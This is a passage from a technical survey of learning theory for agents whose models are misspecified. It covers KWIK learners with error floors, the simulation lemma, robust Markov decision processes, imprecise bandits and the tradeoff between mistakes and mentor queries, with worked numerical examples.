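Half of this floor arises because the learner sees outputs only when it abstains. Suppose instead that it saw every output and always predicted the midpoint. An output more than D above the midpoint would also be more than D above the lowest survivor, which the learner could then remove. Likewise, an output more than D below the midpoint would let it remove the highest survivor. Each error larger than D would therefore remove a hypothesis, so the learner would make at most |H| − 1 such errors. A mentor who watched every step could thus lower the floor to D, but the agent is meant to spare the mentor that work by asking only when it needs to.

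### When the assumed distance is wrong

The learner needs a value for D, and its designers will usually have to guess. If their guess D′ is too high, the learner asks less often and its errors can be as large as D + D′, though this loss is at least predictable.

A guess that is too low can bring back the confident error. Suppose the class contains only formulas A and C. A is now the nearest and is never more than 2 grams off, but the designers assume a limit of 1 gram. For a parcel with one notebook, A predicts 120 grams and C predicts 123, so the learner abstains. The parcel weighs 122 grams, so the learner removes A for being 2 grams off and keeps C, which is 1 gram off. For a parcel of 100 notebooks, it then confidently predicts 10,320 grams when the true weight is about 10,020. Underestimating the limit by 1 gram has led to an error of about 300 grams. Because the learner has only one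 hypothesis left, it will never abstain again and never discover the error.

A larger class might have exposed the mistake. If formula B had also been in the class, it would have survived the first weighing along with C. The two would have disagreed about the large parcel, and its weight would have ruled out both. An empty version space proves that D′ is too small, so the learner could double D′ and start again. But the learner can't count on this, because the wrong hypothesis may be the only one left.

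### Where the extra questions come from

The bound of |H| − 1 abstentions is the same whether or not D is zero. This is consistent with Szita and Szepesvári's finding that agnostic learning can be much slower, because |H| − 1 is only the worst case, and some classes need far fewer abstentions when they contain the truth.

Suppose there are 1,000 lockers and 1,000 hypotheses about their contents. Hypothesis i is that locker i holds a parcel weighing 1 kilogram and every other locker holds i milligrams of dust. If one of the hypotheses is exactly right, the learner has to weigh only one locker, because its weight identifies the locker with the parcel. But suppose the truth may differ from the nearest hypothesis by up to 1 gram. The dust in a locker never weighs more than that, so the lockers without the parcel may all be empty. If an adversary then asks about the lockers in order and the parcel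 is in the last one, any learner that has to be accurate to within 100 grams must abstain 999 times.

Learners designed for exact functions often rely on fine details of the function. If the truth is a weighted sum of ten features and there is no noise, a learner needs at most ten abstentions, because it can compute every other output by combining outputs it has already seen. When the truth is only nearly linear, each of those outputs may be off by D, the distance from the truth to the hypothesis class, and combining them can multiply the error by a factor that depends on the number of features.

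The learner could avoid such combinations by using a grid. Suppose every hypothesis in an infinite class is within r of some member of a finite grid. The truth is then within D + r of the grid, so the finite algorithm makes errors of at most 2D + 2r. A finer grid makes the 2r term, which α stands for, as small as the designers like, but leaves the 2D term unchanged. The drawback is the size of the grid. With ten weights and ten values for each, it has 10 billion members, so the guarantee allows almost 10 billion abstentions.

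Noise makes the learner ask more questions even when the class is small. Suppose that each abstention reveals the true output plus noise that averages zero and stays within an interval of width 1. This covers the case where the true output is a probability and the learner sees only the result of one coin toss. The learner can then compare hypotheses in pairs.

It abstains when the spread exceeds 2D + 2α, and counts the observation towards the contest between the lowest and the highest survivor. If either of them is the nearest hypothesis, the true output lies on its side of their midpoint by more than α. After m observations for the same pair, the learner checks which side of the midpoint they fell on average, and removes the hypothesis on the other side. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray, limits the chance that the nearest hypothesis loses a given contest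 to exp(−2mα²). It takes part in at most |H| − 1 contests, so the learner can keep its total risk below δ with

m = ln((|H| − 1)/δ) / (2α²).

The algorithm's predictions are then within 2D + α of the truth. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a class of two hypotheses needs one contest of 150 observations. Ten hypotheses need up to 45 contests of 260 observations each, or at most 11,700 abstentions. A better algorithm could probably abstain less, but this crude one is enough to show that noise doesn't have to raise the error floor.

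Few KWIK learners are known, which is a limitation whether or not we accept an error floor. According to *reliable prediction*, it is hard to show KWIK-learnability for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors. In *Large-Scale Bandit Problems and KWIK Learning*, Abernethy, Amin and colleagues (2013) similarly name linear regression with noise as the richest problem with a known KWIK algorithm at the time.

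### What the floor costs an agent that acts once at a time

An inaccurate prediction matters to an agent only if it leads to a worse action. Abernethy and colleagues study the simplest case, in which each action earns an immediate payoff between 0 and 1 and has no effect on later rounds. A website choosing an advertisement for each visitor faces roughly this problem. There may be too many combinations of visitors and advertisements to try them all, but a formula relating their features to the payoff can make learning possible.

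In each round, their agent uses a search routine to look for the best action for the current visitor. The routine proposes actions one at a time, and a KWIK learner predicts the payoff of each. If the learner abstains on a proposed action, the agent stops searching, takes that action, and gives the learner the actual payoff. Otherwise, the agent finishes the search and takes the action the routine recommends.

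A round with an abstention can cost at most 1, and there are at most B of them. In all other rounds, the agent loses at most α, provided that the search routine finds an action within α of the best when the predictions are accurate to within α. The learner fails altogether with probability at most δ. The average regret over T rounds is therefore at most

B/T + α + δ.

When the truth is in the class, designers can make α and δ as small as they like, then wait until B/T is small too. With an error floor, the same argument bounds the average loss per round by B/T + 2D + α + δ, if the search routine tolerates the larger errors equally well. For D = 0.01, the floor allows a loss of 0.02 per round forever, or 20,000 over a million rounds. Total regret is no longer limited to a small fraction of the payoffs at stake, but the average loss remains in proportion to D.

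Abernethy and colleagues prove that an ordinary online learner, which sees every output and only has to keep its average error low, cannot in general replace a KWIK learner. They construct a class that has an efficient online learner of this kind, and for which finding the best action is easy if the payoffs are available. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient agent can bring its average regret to zero on that class. Accurate predictions on most inputs are not enough when the agent's own choices determine which payoffs it sees.

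### How the floor grows with the horizon

If actions have lasting effects, small errors in predicting the next state can add up. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The highest possible value is then 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

Take two environments that have the same states and actions. For every state and action, their expected rewards differ by at most ε_R, and their probabilities for the next state differ by at most ε_T in total variation distance. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, states that the value of any policy differs between the two environments by at most

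(ε_R(1 − γ) + ε_T) / (1 − γ)².

To derive it, let Δ be the largest difference in the policy's value from any state. The immediate reward contributes at most ε_R to this difference. The probabilities of the next state contribute at most γε_T/(1 − γ), because the values of the states all lie in a range of length 1/(1 − γ). Whatever happens after that contributes at most γΔ. So

Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(1 − γ) + γΔ,

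and solving for Δ gives the lemma, with a factor of γ to spare.

With no error in the rewards and a transition error of 0.001, the bound depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks:

| γ | Highest possible value | Bound on the difference | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

The actual error can come close to the bound. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down, after which it earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, a model in which it never breaks down puts its value at 100. If it has a 0.001 chance of breaking down at each step, its true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. The model's error is about 9, compared with the lemma's bound of 10.

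### KWIK-Rmax with an inaccurate model

KWIK-Rmax is the usual way to turn a KWIK learner of transitions and rewards into an agent. The agent uses the learner's predictions in its model of the environment, and where the learner abstains, it assumes that the action leads to the highest possible value. It then follows the policy that looks best in this model, and whenever it tries an action on which the learner had abstained, it tells the learner the outcome. The same optimism led the agent in the navigation task to try the unknown path.

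Let Δ now be the simulation lemma's bound for the learner's errors, including its floor. The model underrates the best policy by at most Δ, since optimism about unknown actions can only raise its value. The model may also overrate the policy that the agent chooses by Δ, and by a further amount if that policy is likely to reach an unknown action. Suppose p is the probability of reaching one, with later arrivals discounted. Then the agent's shortfall compared with the best policy is at most

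2Δ + p/(1 − γ).

The second term can't stay large forever. With γ = 0.99, if the shortfall exceeds 2Δ by more than 5 points, p must be above 0.05. The agent then has at least a 1 in 40 chance of reaching an unknown action within the next 368 steps. Each visit uses up one of the learner's B abstentions, so on average the agent takes at most about 15,000 steps with a shortfall this large per allowed abstention.

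The first term remains no matter how long the agent runs. Suppose the nearest world-model is a per-step distance ε of 0.0005 from the truth, and the learner's floor is twice that. Then ε_T is 0.001, Δ is 10, and under the guarantee the agent can still fall 20 points short of the best policy on a scale of 100. This is consistent with Szita and Szepesvári's result that efficient learning still gives an efficient agent, because B still limits how long exploration takes. But "efficient" describes how quickly the agent reaches its final level of performance, which may not be very good.

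KWIK-Rmax also seeks out state-action pairs whose outcomes it can't yet predict, which is a bad idea where some mistakes are permanent. The simulation lemma holds for every policy, including one that combines the agent's actions with a mentor's, so it also covers an agent that hands control to a mentor at those steps instead of exploring.

### Carrying over a guarantee as a whole

Many guarantees are about events rather than average rewards, for example that an agent makes at most 50 mentor queries. If a theorem covers the world-model nearest the truth, a simple argument extends it to the truth for a limited time, for any agent algorithm.

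Let ν be the nearest world-model, and suppose that the theorem limits the probability of failure in ν to δ. The failure can be any event that depends only on the first T steps. Now imagine running the agent in ν and in the true environment side by side, with the same random numbers for the agent and its mentor. As long as the two histories agree, the agent and the mentor behave identically in both. The total variation distance between the next outcomes is at most ε, so it is possible to draw them jointly in such a way that they differ with probability at most ε. Over T steps, the probability that the histories ever come apart is at most εT. If they never do, a failure occurs in both runs or in neither. The probability of failure in the true environment is therefore at most

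δ + εT.

For ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, this adds 0.1 to the failure probability, so a guarantee that holds with probability 95% in the model holds with probability at least 85% in reality. Once T reaches 1/ε, or 10,000 steps here, the bound guarantees nothing. A more careful calculation replaces εT with 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which grows more slowly but still adds 0.63 at 10,000 steps and 0.95 at 30,000.

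Without further assumptions about the agent, this guarantee cannot be improved much. Suppose each step has a 0.0001 chance of producing an outcome to which ν gives probability zero, and the learner discards any hypothesis that gave probability zero to an outcome it observes. The learner will discard ν within 1,000 steps with probability 9.5%, and after that the theorem gives no guarantee.

However, the bound can be far too loose for a learner designed to tolerate errors. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.51, and the two hypotheses are 0.50 and 0.90. Here ε is 0.01, so the general argument gives no guarantee after 100 tosses. The learner that holds contests needs 150 tosses, but with probability at least 95% it then settles permanently on 0.50, which is within 0.01 of the truth. The general argument counts every difference between the two runs as a failure, but an occasional extra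 head has little effect on this learner.

The distinction matters for the pessimistic agent, whose proofs were not designed with such a tolerance. Cohen and Hutter's results on mentor-level value and vanishing query probability concern the limit of an endless run, and for any positive ε the bound runs out long before that. Their theorem on respect for precedent does carry over for a while. If the nearest world-model ν and its modified twin are in the class, the probability that the agent is the first to cause the event E within T steps is at most

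(1 − β)/(c_E × w(ν)) + εT.

Designers can shrink the first term by moving β closer to 1, which makes the agent more pessimistic, but the second term doesn't depend on β.

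## Use hypotheses that describe the environment only in part

Both remedies so far rely on hypotheses that give a definite prediction for every situation. A hypothesis can also make no prediction for some situations, or give only a range of probabilities. "The caretaker keeps the valve closed, except perhaps on 1 January" is true, although it makes no prediction for one day of the year. "The machine breaks down with a probability between 0 and 0.005 per step" can be true of a machine whose breakdown rate changes with the weather, as long as the rate stays in that range.

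A partial hypothesis is a set of possible environments, and it is true if the actual environment is in the set. Designers can often find such a set when they can't find an exact model, but the agent can then rely only on what holds for every environment in the set.

### Robust Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces each of these distributions with an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution the agent considers possible. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) constructed policies that maximize the worst-case return over such sets.

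The ambiguity sets are *rectangular* if there is a separate set P(s, a) for each state s and action a, and the choice from one set doesn't restrict the choice from any other. It helps to imagine an opponent, "nature", who picks a distribution from P(s, a) whenever the agent takes action a in state s. As Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, explain, this structure makes it possible to compute the worst case one step at a time. With discounting, the robust Bellman equation is

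V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ],

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward and the sum runs over the next states s′. A program can solve it by starting with V = 0 everywhere and applying the right-hand side until the values settle.

Suppose a machine is either working or broken, and can run fast or gently. Once broken, it stays broken and earns nothing, so that state has value 0. If the agent always uses the same setting and the machine breaks down with probability q per step, the value of a working machine is V = R + γ(1 − q)V, where R is the reward per step. For γ = 0.99, this gives V = R/(0.01 + 0.99q), and the worst case is the highest q in the set.

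| Setting | Reward per step | Estimated q | Ambiguity set for q | Value at the estimate | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0.002 | 0 to 0.005 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| Gentle | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0 to 0.002 | 81.9 | 75.1 |

An agent that trusts the estimates runs the machine fast, while a robust agent runs it gently. The robust agent does 1.6 points worse if the estimates are exactly right, but at least 8.2 points better if the fast setting's true breakdown probability is 0.005.

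The worst-case value is a valid lower bound on the real value whenever the true distributions lie in the ambiguity sets. To see why, fix a policy and let V be its robust value. The true distribution is one of the candidates for the minimum, so putting it in place of the minimum can only raise the right-hand side:

V(s) ≤ R(s, a) + γ Σ p_true(s′)V(s′).

The same inequality applies to each V(s′), and then to the states after that. After n substitutions, the right-hand side is the expected discounted reward from n steps in the true environment, plus a remainder that shrinks like γⁿ. As n goes to infinity, the right-hand side converges to the policy's true value.

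This argument, unlike the one for the KWIK coin learner, doesn't require the true distribution to be the same on every visit. The breakdown rate may depend on the season, or on how the agent treated the machine last month, provided it stays in range.

Rectangular sets can make the agent more cautious than the evidence warrants. Suppose a coin has a fixed probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and an agent bets on heads at odd steps and on tails at even steps. The agent will win half its bets on average, whatever that probability is. But if odd and even steps count as different states, rectangular sets allow the probability of heads to differ between them, so the worst-case win rate is 40%.

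### What the radius has to cover

A common ambiguity set contains every distribution within total variation distance ρ of an estimate. The radius ρ can cover both sampling error and misspecification.

Suppose the true environment is always within ε of some Markov model. An agent tries an action n times in the same state and records how often the machine breaks down. On each trial, the true probability is within ε of the model's, so the average of the true probabilities is too. By a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent trials, the observed frequency is within

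s = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of that average with probability at least 1 − δ. On the next trial, the true probability may be ε away from the model on the other side. The radius therefore has to be ρ = s + 2ε. For ε = 0.0005 and δ = 0.05:

| Trials | Sampling error s | Radius ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.137 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0146 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0024 |

More data reduce the first term but not the second, which resembles the 2D floor for KWIK learners. If designers leave out the 2ε, the set may eventually shrink enough to exclude the truth, making the lower bound invalid.

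A large radius makes the agent short-sighted. For example, with γ = 0.99, a machine that earns 1 per step and has never broken down in tests has a robust value of about 50 for ρ = 0.01 and only 9 for ρ = 0.1, out of a maximum of 100. Lu and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the robust values of any two states differ by at most 1/ρ, however long the task lasts. In the worst case, the agent moves to the worst state with probability ρ at every step, so being in a good state is an advantage for only about 1/ρ steps.

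Robustness doesn't lower the error floor either. Any two environments in the ambiguity sets differ by at most 2ρ per step, so when the rewards are known, the simulation lemma bounds the robust policy's shortfall by 2ρ/(1 − γ)². With unlimited data and ε = 0.0005, ρ is 0.001, and for γ = 0.99 the bound is 20 points, the same as for KWIK-Rmax. But the designers do get a lower bound on the agent's real performance, as long as the ambiguity sets contain the true environment.

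The pessimistic agent also plans for the worst case over a set, its top-β set, but that set consists of complete world-models, and the proofs assume that one of them is true. More pessimism isn't always better. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

### Failures that nobody has seen

Robust methods need a way to choose these sets. Cohen and Hutter object that the methods assume approximate knowledge of the transition probabilities for every state and action. An agent could gain this knowledge only by exploring, and it would have to observe every failure state that a robust policy should avoid.

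To be 95% confident that the old bridge collapses on fewer than 1 in 100 crossings, the delivery agent would need 299 crossings without a collapse, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. But if the risk is exactly 1 in 100, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 299 crossings ends in a collapse.

One reply is that the lower bound holds even when the ambiguity sets are large. For an action that nobody has tried, designers can use the set of all distributions. The robust agent then values the action as if it led straight to the worst state, and will usually choose something else. An agent that knows nothing about the bridge may miss a shortcut, but the guarantee still holds.

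A mentor's data or prior knowledge can then narrow the sets that matter. If the mentor has driven the usual road 10,000 times, the agent can use a radius of about 0.015 there without taking any risks itself. An engineer's report might bound the probability of a collapse without anyone crossing the bridge.

This answers only part of the objection. If the mentor always avoids the bridge and nobody has inspected it, the agent will never learn that it is safe. Cohen and Hutter also worry most about failures that the designers haven't thought of, and an ambiguity set over a fixed list of states cannot include a state missing from the list. The designers could add a catch-all state, "something else went wrong", with zero reward forever, but they would still have to decide how likely it might be.

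### Learning a robust policy by trial and error

Lu and colleagues prove a theorem about a similar difficulty. Their agent learns in a training environment, such as a simulator, at the centre of the ambiguity sets. Its regret is the total shortfall in *robust* value over K episodes, so it has to prepare for environments it never experiences. *ORVIT* (2025) and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) define regret the same way.

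The paper's hard example has a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state that gives none. In training, the agent starts in the good state and always stays there. From the bad state, one of two actions leads back to the good state with probability p, and the other with a lower probability q. The two possible training environments differ only in which action is better. Nature can move the agent to the bad state with probability ρ, so a robust policy has to take the better action there, but the agent can't learn in training which one that is.

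In a three-step episode with ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, choosing the wrong action in the bad state lowers the robust value by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.04. Since the agent can only guess, its expected loss is at least 0.02 per episode in one of the two environments, however many episodes it trains for. A tiny chance of reaching the bad state in training would hardly help, because the agent would need an enormous number of episodes to learn anything about that state.

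The problem becomes solvable if the lowest robust value of any state is zero. A failure state that gives no reward and has no exit, for example, satisfies this condition. At worst, the agent then ends up in a state with a value of zero, where it doesn't need to learn how to act. Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows as √K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Permanent failure is therefore easier to handle than a bad state with an exit, provided the designers already know that failure has a value of zero.

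The problem is also solvable with ambiguity sets in which no outcome is more than a fixed number of times as probable as in training. This is the η measure of distance, and it rules out outcomes that never occur in training. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) proves a √K bound, under further assumptions, for sets based on relative entropy, but the bound contains a factor that grows as the radius shrinks. Lu and colleagues also report that an earlier √K claim, by Dong and colleagues (2022), has a flawed proof.

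These results suit an agent that trains in a simulator and then moves to the real world. An agent that learns in the real world gets its data from the true environment, which may lie anywhere in the ambiguity sets and may change within them.

### Competing with the best true guarantee

When hypotheses are sets, several may be true at once, and some will be more useful than others. For example, "the reward is at least 0" and "the reward is at least 0.7" can both be true, but the second is more useful. A natural requirement is that the agent do at least as well as the best worst-case guarantee that any true hypothesis gives. Problems in which some hypothesis is true in this partial sense are called *quasi-realizable*, and the theory of such problems is now known as infra-Bayesianism.

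A bandit problem shows how this differs from the realizable and agnostic settings. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses an option, called an arm, and receives a reward. Suppose there is an arm for every number between 0 and 1, and each arm has a fixed reward, also between 0 and 1.

In the realizable version, the reward is a polynomial in the arm's number, with known maximum degree d. The agent can try d + 1 arms, work out the polynomial, and choose the arm where it is highest. In the agnostic version, the rewards may follow any pattern and the agent still has to find the best arm. No algorithm can guarantee this, because there are infinitely many arms and the best one may have a much higher reward than its neighbours.

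In the quasi-realizable version, each hypothesis is a polynomial of degree at most d, and it is true if every arm's reward is at least the polynomial's value at that arm. The rewards can otherwise have any shape. The agent has to get at least as much reward as the highest peak of any true polynomial. To do so, it can pick a polynomial with the highest peak among those that don't exceed the observed reward at any arm tried so far, then try the arm at that peak.

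Take d = 2 and polynomials with values between 0 and 1. Suppose arm x gives reward 3.2x(1 − x), except arm 0.137, which gives reward 1. If several polynomials tie for the highest peak, the agent may choose any of them.

| Step | Arm tried | Reward | Highest peak still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1, for example at arm 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1, for example at arm 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.8, at arm 0.5 |

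After three steps, every remaining polynomial is zero at both ends, so it has the form cx(1 − x), and the reward at arm 0.5 means c is at most 3.2. The agent returns to arm 0.5 and receives 0.8 from then on. It misses the arm with reward 1, which would count as a failure in the agnostic setting. But no true lower bound in the class has a peak above 0.8, so the agent meets the requirement here.

The requirement can also be very weak. Suppose three arms give a reward of 0 and all the others give 1. A polynomial of degree 2 that is zero at three points is zero everywhere, so the only true lower bound is 0, and an agent that gets no reward satisfies the requirement. A class with more flexible lower bounds would give a better guarantee but would probably take longer to learn.

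### Regret bounds for sets of distributions

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proves regret bounds for problems of this kind with random outcomes. Each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The outcome distribution may be any member of this set, and it may change each round depending on the whole history. The regret over N rounds is N times the highest worst-case expected reward of any arm, minus the agent's expected total reward.

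One of the thesis's examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Residents make a fixed number of leisure trips on average, but nobody can predict how they will divide them between the beach and the cinema. A hypothesis gives the average number of leisure trips and the average number of trips on a third road, but leaves the division open. The city can then learn these averages and choose timings that work well however people divide their trips.

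Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what happens within it. It starts with all the hypotheses and picks the one with the best worst-case reward. It plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome can narrow down the hypotheses substantially, discards those that don't fit, and repeats. Over N rounds, its regret grows as √N, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. If the gap between good and bad arms is clear enough, the regret grows only logarithmically.

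The bound requires the sets to follow from linear equations for the average outcome, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equal this total". Inequalities can be much harder to learn from. For one family of hypotheses based on inequalities, the thesis shows that regret must grow at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the space of arms. When D = 21, the exponent is 0.9, so halving the average regret could take about 1,000 times as many rounds. Kosoy adds that simple inequalities on the expected reward often lead to poor bounds for similar reasons. The polynomial lower bounds are also inequalities, so their quick success in a noise-free example with d = 2 is weak evidence of how they would do in harder cases.

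Appel and Kosoy (2025) develop a more general theory in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. They criticize error floors because the model usually has to be close to the truth in every state, whereas realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. A set-valued hypothesis can leave the environment's behavior outside those regions unspecified. For example, a household robot could use ordinary probabilities for the objects it moves and broad sets of probabilities for the people around it.

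For a finite class, the prediction method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market's odds are the agent's predictions. If the odds lie outside a hypothesis's set, its bettor bets against them. The algorithm chooses the odds so that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The bettor for a true hypothesis tends to profit whenever the odds are outside its set, but it can never own more than the total wealth, so the odds can't keep falling far outside the set.

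The resulting bound resembles the realizable one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected squared Hellinger distances between the odds and a true hypothesis's set add up to at most ln(2|H|/δ) over the entire run. (Hellinger distance is another measure of how far apart two distributions are.) For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the total is at most 10.6. The betting argument requires only a set that contains the truth, unlike Cohen and Hutter's argument about posterior weights.

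An agent's predictions can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the hypothesis guarantees that an arm yields a reward of at least 0.7, the arm actually yields 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. This prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but too optimistic, so the agent may prefer this arm to a better one. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits when the market predicts more reward than the agent receives.

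They apply the theory to episodes in a robust Markov decision process whose ambiguity sets are unknown. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the regret is at most about H√(S³AT), leaving out constants and logarithms. The previous bound grew as T^(2/3). The new bound is still large in practice. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the average regret under this formula falls below 0.1 only after 40 million episodes, on a scale where the guaranteed reward per episode is at most 1. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows as √T.

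This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem about good and bad states, because the regret here counts only the rewards that the agent actually receives. An agent that stays in the good state loses no reward by not knowing how to leave the bad one. If nature sends it to the bad state, it can start learning then.

### Traps and mentor queries

Neither set of regret bounds involves a mentor or counts abstentions. The agents learn about an action by trying it, and the theorems don't limit the harm one bad action might do. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2019 regret bound by Kosoy for an agent with an expert mentor, but that bound assumes a finite set of models that contains the truth.

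The regret bounds also guarantee almost nothing about traps. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis assigns each action a fixed set of possible outcome distributions, and the environment's outcome distribution must be in that set after every history. Suppose one action permanently reduces the reward for every action to zero. Because the sets are fixed, a true hypothesis must then allow zero reward for every action from the first round. The best worst-case reward is therefore zero, and an agent that takes the ruinous action in the first round has no regret. Dividing the run into episodes avoids this problem only if the damage never lasts beyond the end of an episode.

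Partial hypotheses can be combined with KWIK learning, at least in simple cases. Suppose the valve learner has two hypotheses, "open every day except perhaps 1 January" and "closed every day except perhaps 1 January". The learner abstains whenever the hypotheses disagree, and also on 1 January, when neither makes a prediction. If the run starts on 1 January, the learner abstains that day and the next. On 2 January it observes that the valve is closed and removes the wrong hypothesis, so it correctly predicts "closed" for the rest of the year.

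Unlike the original valve learner, this one never makes a mistake, but it has to abstain again every 1 January. It abstains 11 times over ten years, and no fixed abstention bound B holds over an unlimited run.

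## How many mistakes and questions a few exceptions cost

The caretaker in the valve example is only one exception away from "always closed". Each such exception adds about one mistake to the guarantee if the learner sees the correct label in every round and its designers tolerate at least ℓ mistakes. If they tolerate fewer, no finite number of questions is enough. If the learner sees labels only when it asks, a single exception that keeps coming back can cause unlimited mistakes.

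### Trading mistakes for questions

KWIK's ban on mistakes can force a learner to abstain many times even when the truth is in the class. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) allowed k mistakes, in a model with two labels where the learner sees the correct one after every round. They showed that the learner then needs at most (k+1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions for a finite class H.

A simple rule for k = 1 shows why making one mistake can spare the learner so many questions. Suppose the class has 1,000 hypotheses. When the surviving ones disagree about an input, the learner counts those in the minority.

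- If the minority has at least 32 members, the learner abstains. Whichever label it sees removes at least 32 hypotheses, so this happens at most 31 times.
- If the minority has 31 members or fewer, the learner predicts the majority's label. If this is wrong, only the minority survives, and the enumeration algorithm then needs at most 30 more abstentions.

The learner therefore abstains at most 61 times and makes at most one mistake. The formula gives an upper bound of 63 abstentions, and enumeration without mistakes could require 999.

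Zhang and Chaudhuri found the best deterministic strategy for any class. Their extended Littlestone dimension is the largest total number of mistakes and abstentions that an adversary can force on a learner that makes at most k mistakes. When the surviving hypotheses disagree, the optimal learner works out how many more mistakes and abstentions the adversary could force after a wrong "+", a wrong "−", or an abstention, and chooses the option with the smallest number.

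For n threshold rules, like the four in the earlier example, the extended dimension is the largest t for which

1 + t + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, k+1) ≤ n,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from t. With 1,000 rules, this gives 999 rounds for k = 0, 44 for k = 1 and 18 for k = 2. For k = 9 it gives 9, and the learner no longer needs to abstain at all, because 9 is the Littlestone dimension of the class (the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that never abstains).

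### Why fewer than ℓ mistakes are too few

Zhang and Chaudhuri study the case where the truth can differ from some hypothesis on up to ℓ inputs. They prove that a learner that guarantees fewer than ℓ mistakes may have to abstain an unlimited number of times, even if the class has only one hypothesis.

Suppose the hypothesis is "every input is +", the supply of inputs is endless, and a deterministic learner guarantees at most k mistakes, where k < ℓ. In each round, the adversary presents a new input and responds as follows.

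1. If the learner predicts +, the label is −. The learner has made a mistake, and the adversary has used one exception.
2. If the learner predicts −, the label is +. The learner has made a mistake, and the adversary has used no exception.
3. If the learner abstains, the label is +, which again uses no exception.

Every prediction is a mistake, so a learner that predicted k + 1 times would break its guarantee. The adversary would have used at most k + 1 exceptions by then, within the limit of ℓ. So the learner can predict at most k times and must abstain in every other round, however long the run lasts. A larger class doesn't help, because the adversary can pick one hypothesis and ignore the others.

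This class is no longer hard when k = ℓ, because the learner can predict + every time and make at most ℓ mistakes without abstaining.

The lower bound also holds for randomized learners. Take ℓ = 5 and a learner that guarantees at most 4 mistakes on average. Suppose the adversary knows the learner's probabilities and chooses the label − when the learner predicts + with probability at least 0.9, and + otherwise. The label can be − at most four times, since five such rounds would produce at least 4.5 mistakes on average. In every other round, the learner predicts − or abstains with a combined probability above 0.1. Predicting − is a mistake in these rounds, so the probabilities of predicting − can add up to at most 4 over the whole run. The expected number of abstentions therefore grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

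For infinite classes, the minimum number of mistakes can be higher. Consider the class of all hypotheses that label every input + except at most d inputs. This class has Littlestone dimension d. A truth that differs from one of these hypotheses on ℓ inputs labels every input + except at most ℓ + d inputs. The same argument shows that a learner must allow at least ℓ + d mistakes to have any bound on its abstentions.

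### What ℓ or more mistakes buy

For k ≥ ℓ and a finite class, Zhang and Chaudhuri's solution is to enlarge the class. Their learner runs the optimal strategy on the set of all functions that differ from some hypothesis on at most ℓ inputs. This set may be infinite, but the number of rounds with a mistake or an abstention is still at most

e(k+1)|H|^(1/(k+1−ℓ)),

where e is about 2.718. The exponent is the one from the realizable case with k − ℓ in place of k, so only mistakes beyond the first ℓ reduce it.

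Their proof also gives a tighter bound, which is easy to work out by computer. For 1,000 hypotheses and five exceptions:

| Permitted mistakes k | Bound from the formula | Tighter bound from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | None |
| 5 | About 16,300 | 6,003 |
| 6 | About 602 | 209 |
| 7 | About 217 | 74 |
| 10 | About 95 | 32 |

Allowing five mistakes instead of four makes the bound finite, and allowing two more reduces it by a factor of about 75. Designers who can tolerate a few mistakes beyond ℓ therefore have good reason to allow them.

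With a large enough mistake budget, a learner that sees every label never has to abstain. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, bound the expected mistakes of a randomized learner by

ℓ + √(2ℓ ln|H|) + ln|H|,

which is about 20 for the same class and five exceptions. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, showed that the best possible number is ℓ plus a term of order √(ℓd) + d, where d is the Littlestone dimension.

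For deterministic learners that cannot abstain, the ℓ in the mistake bound becomes 2ℓ. With only the hypotheses "always +" and "always −", an adversary can contradict every prediction for 2ℓ + 1 rounds. The learner is then wrong 2ℓ + 1 times, although one of the hypotheses is wrong at most ℓ times. A learner that may abstain can keep its mistakes down to ℓ.

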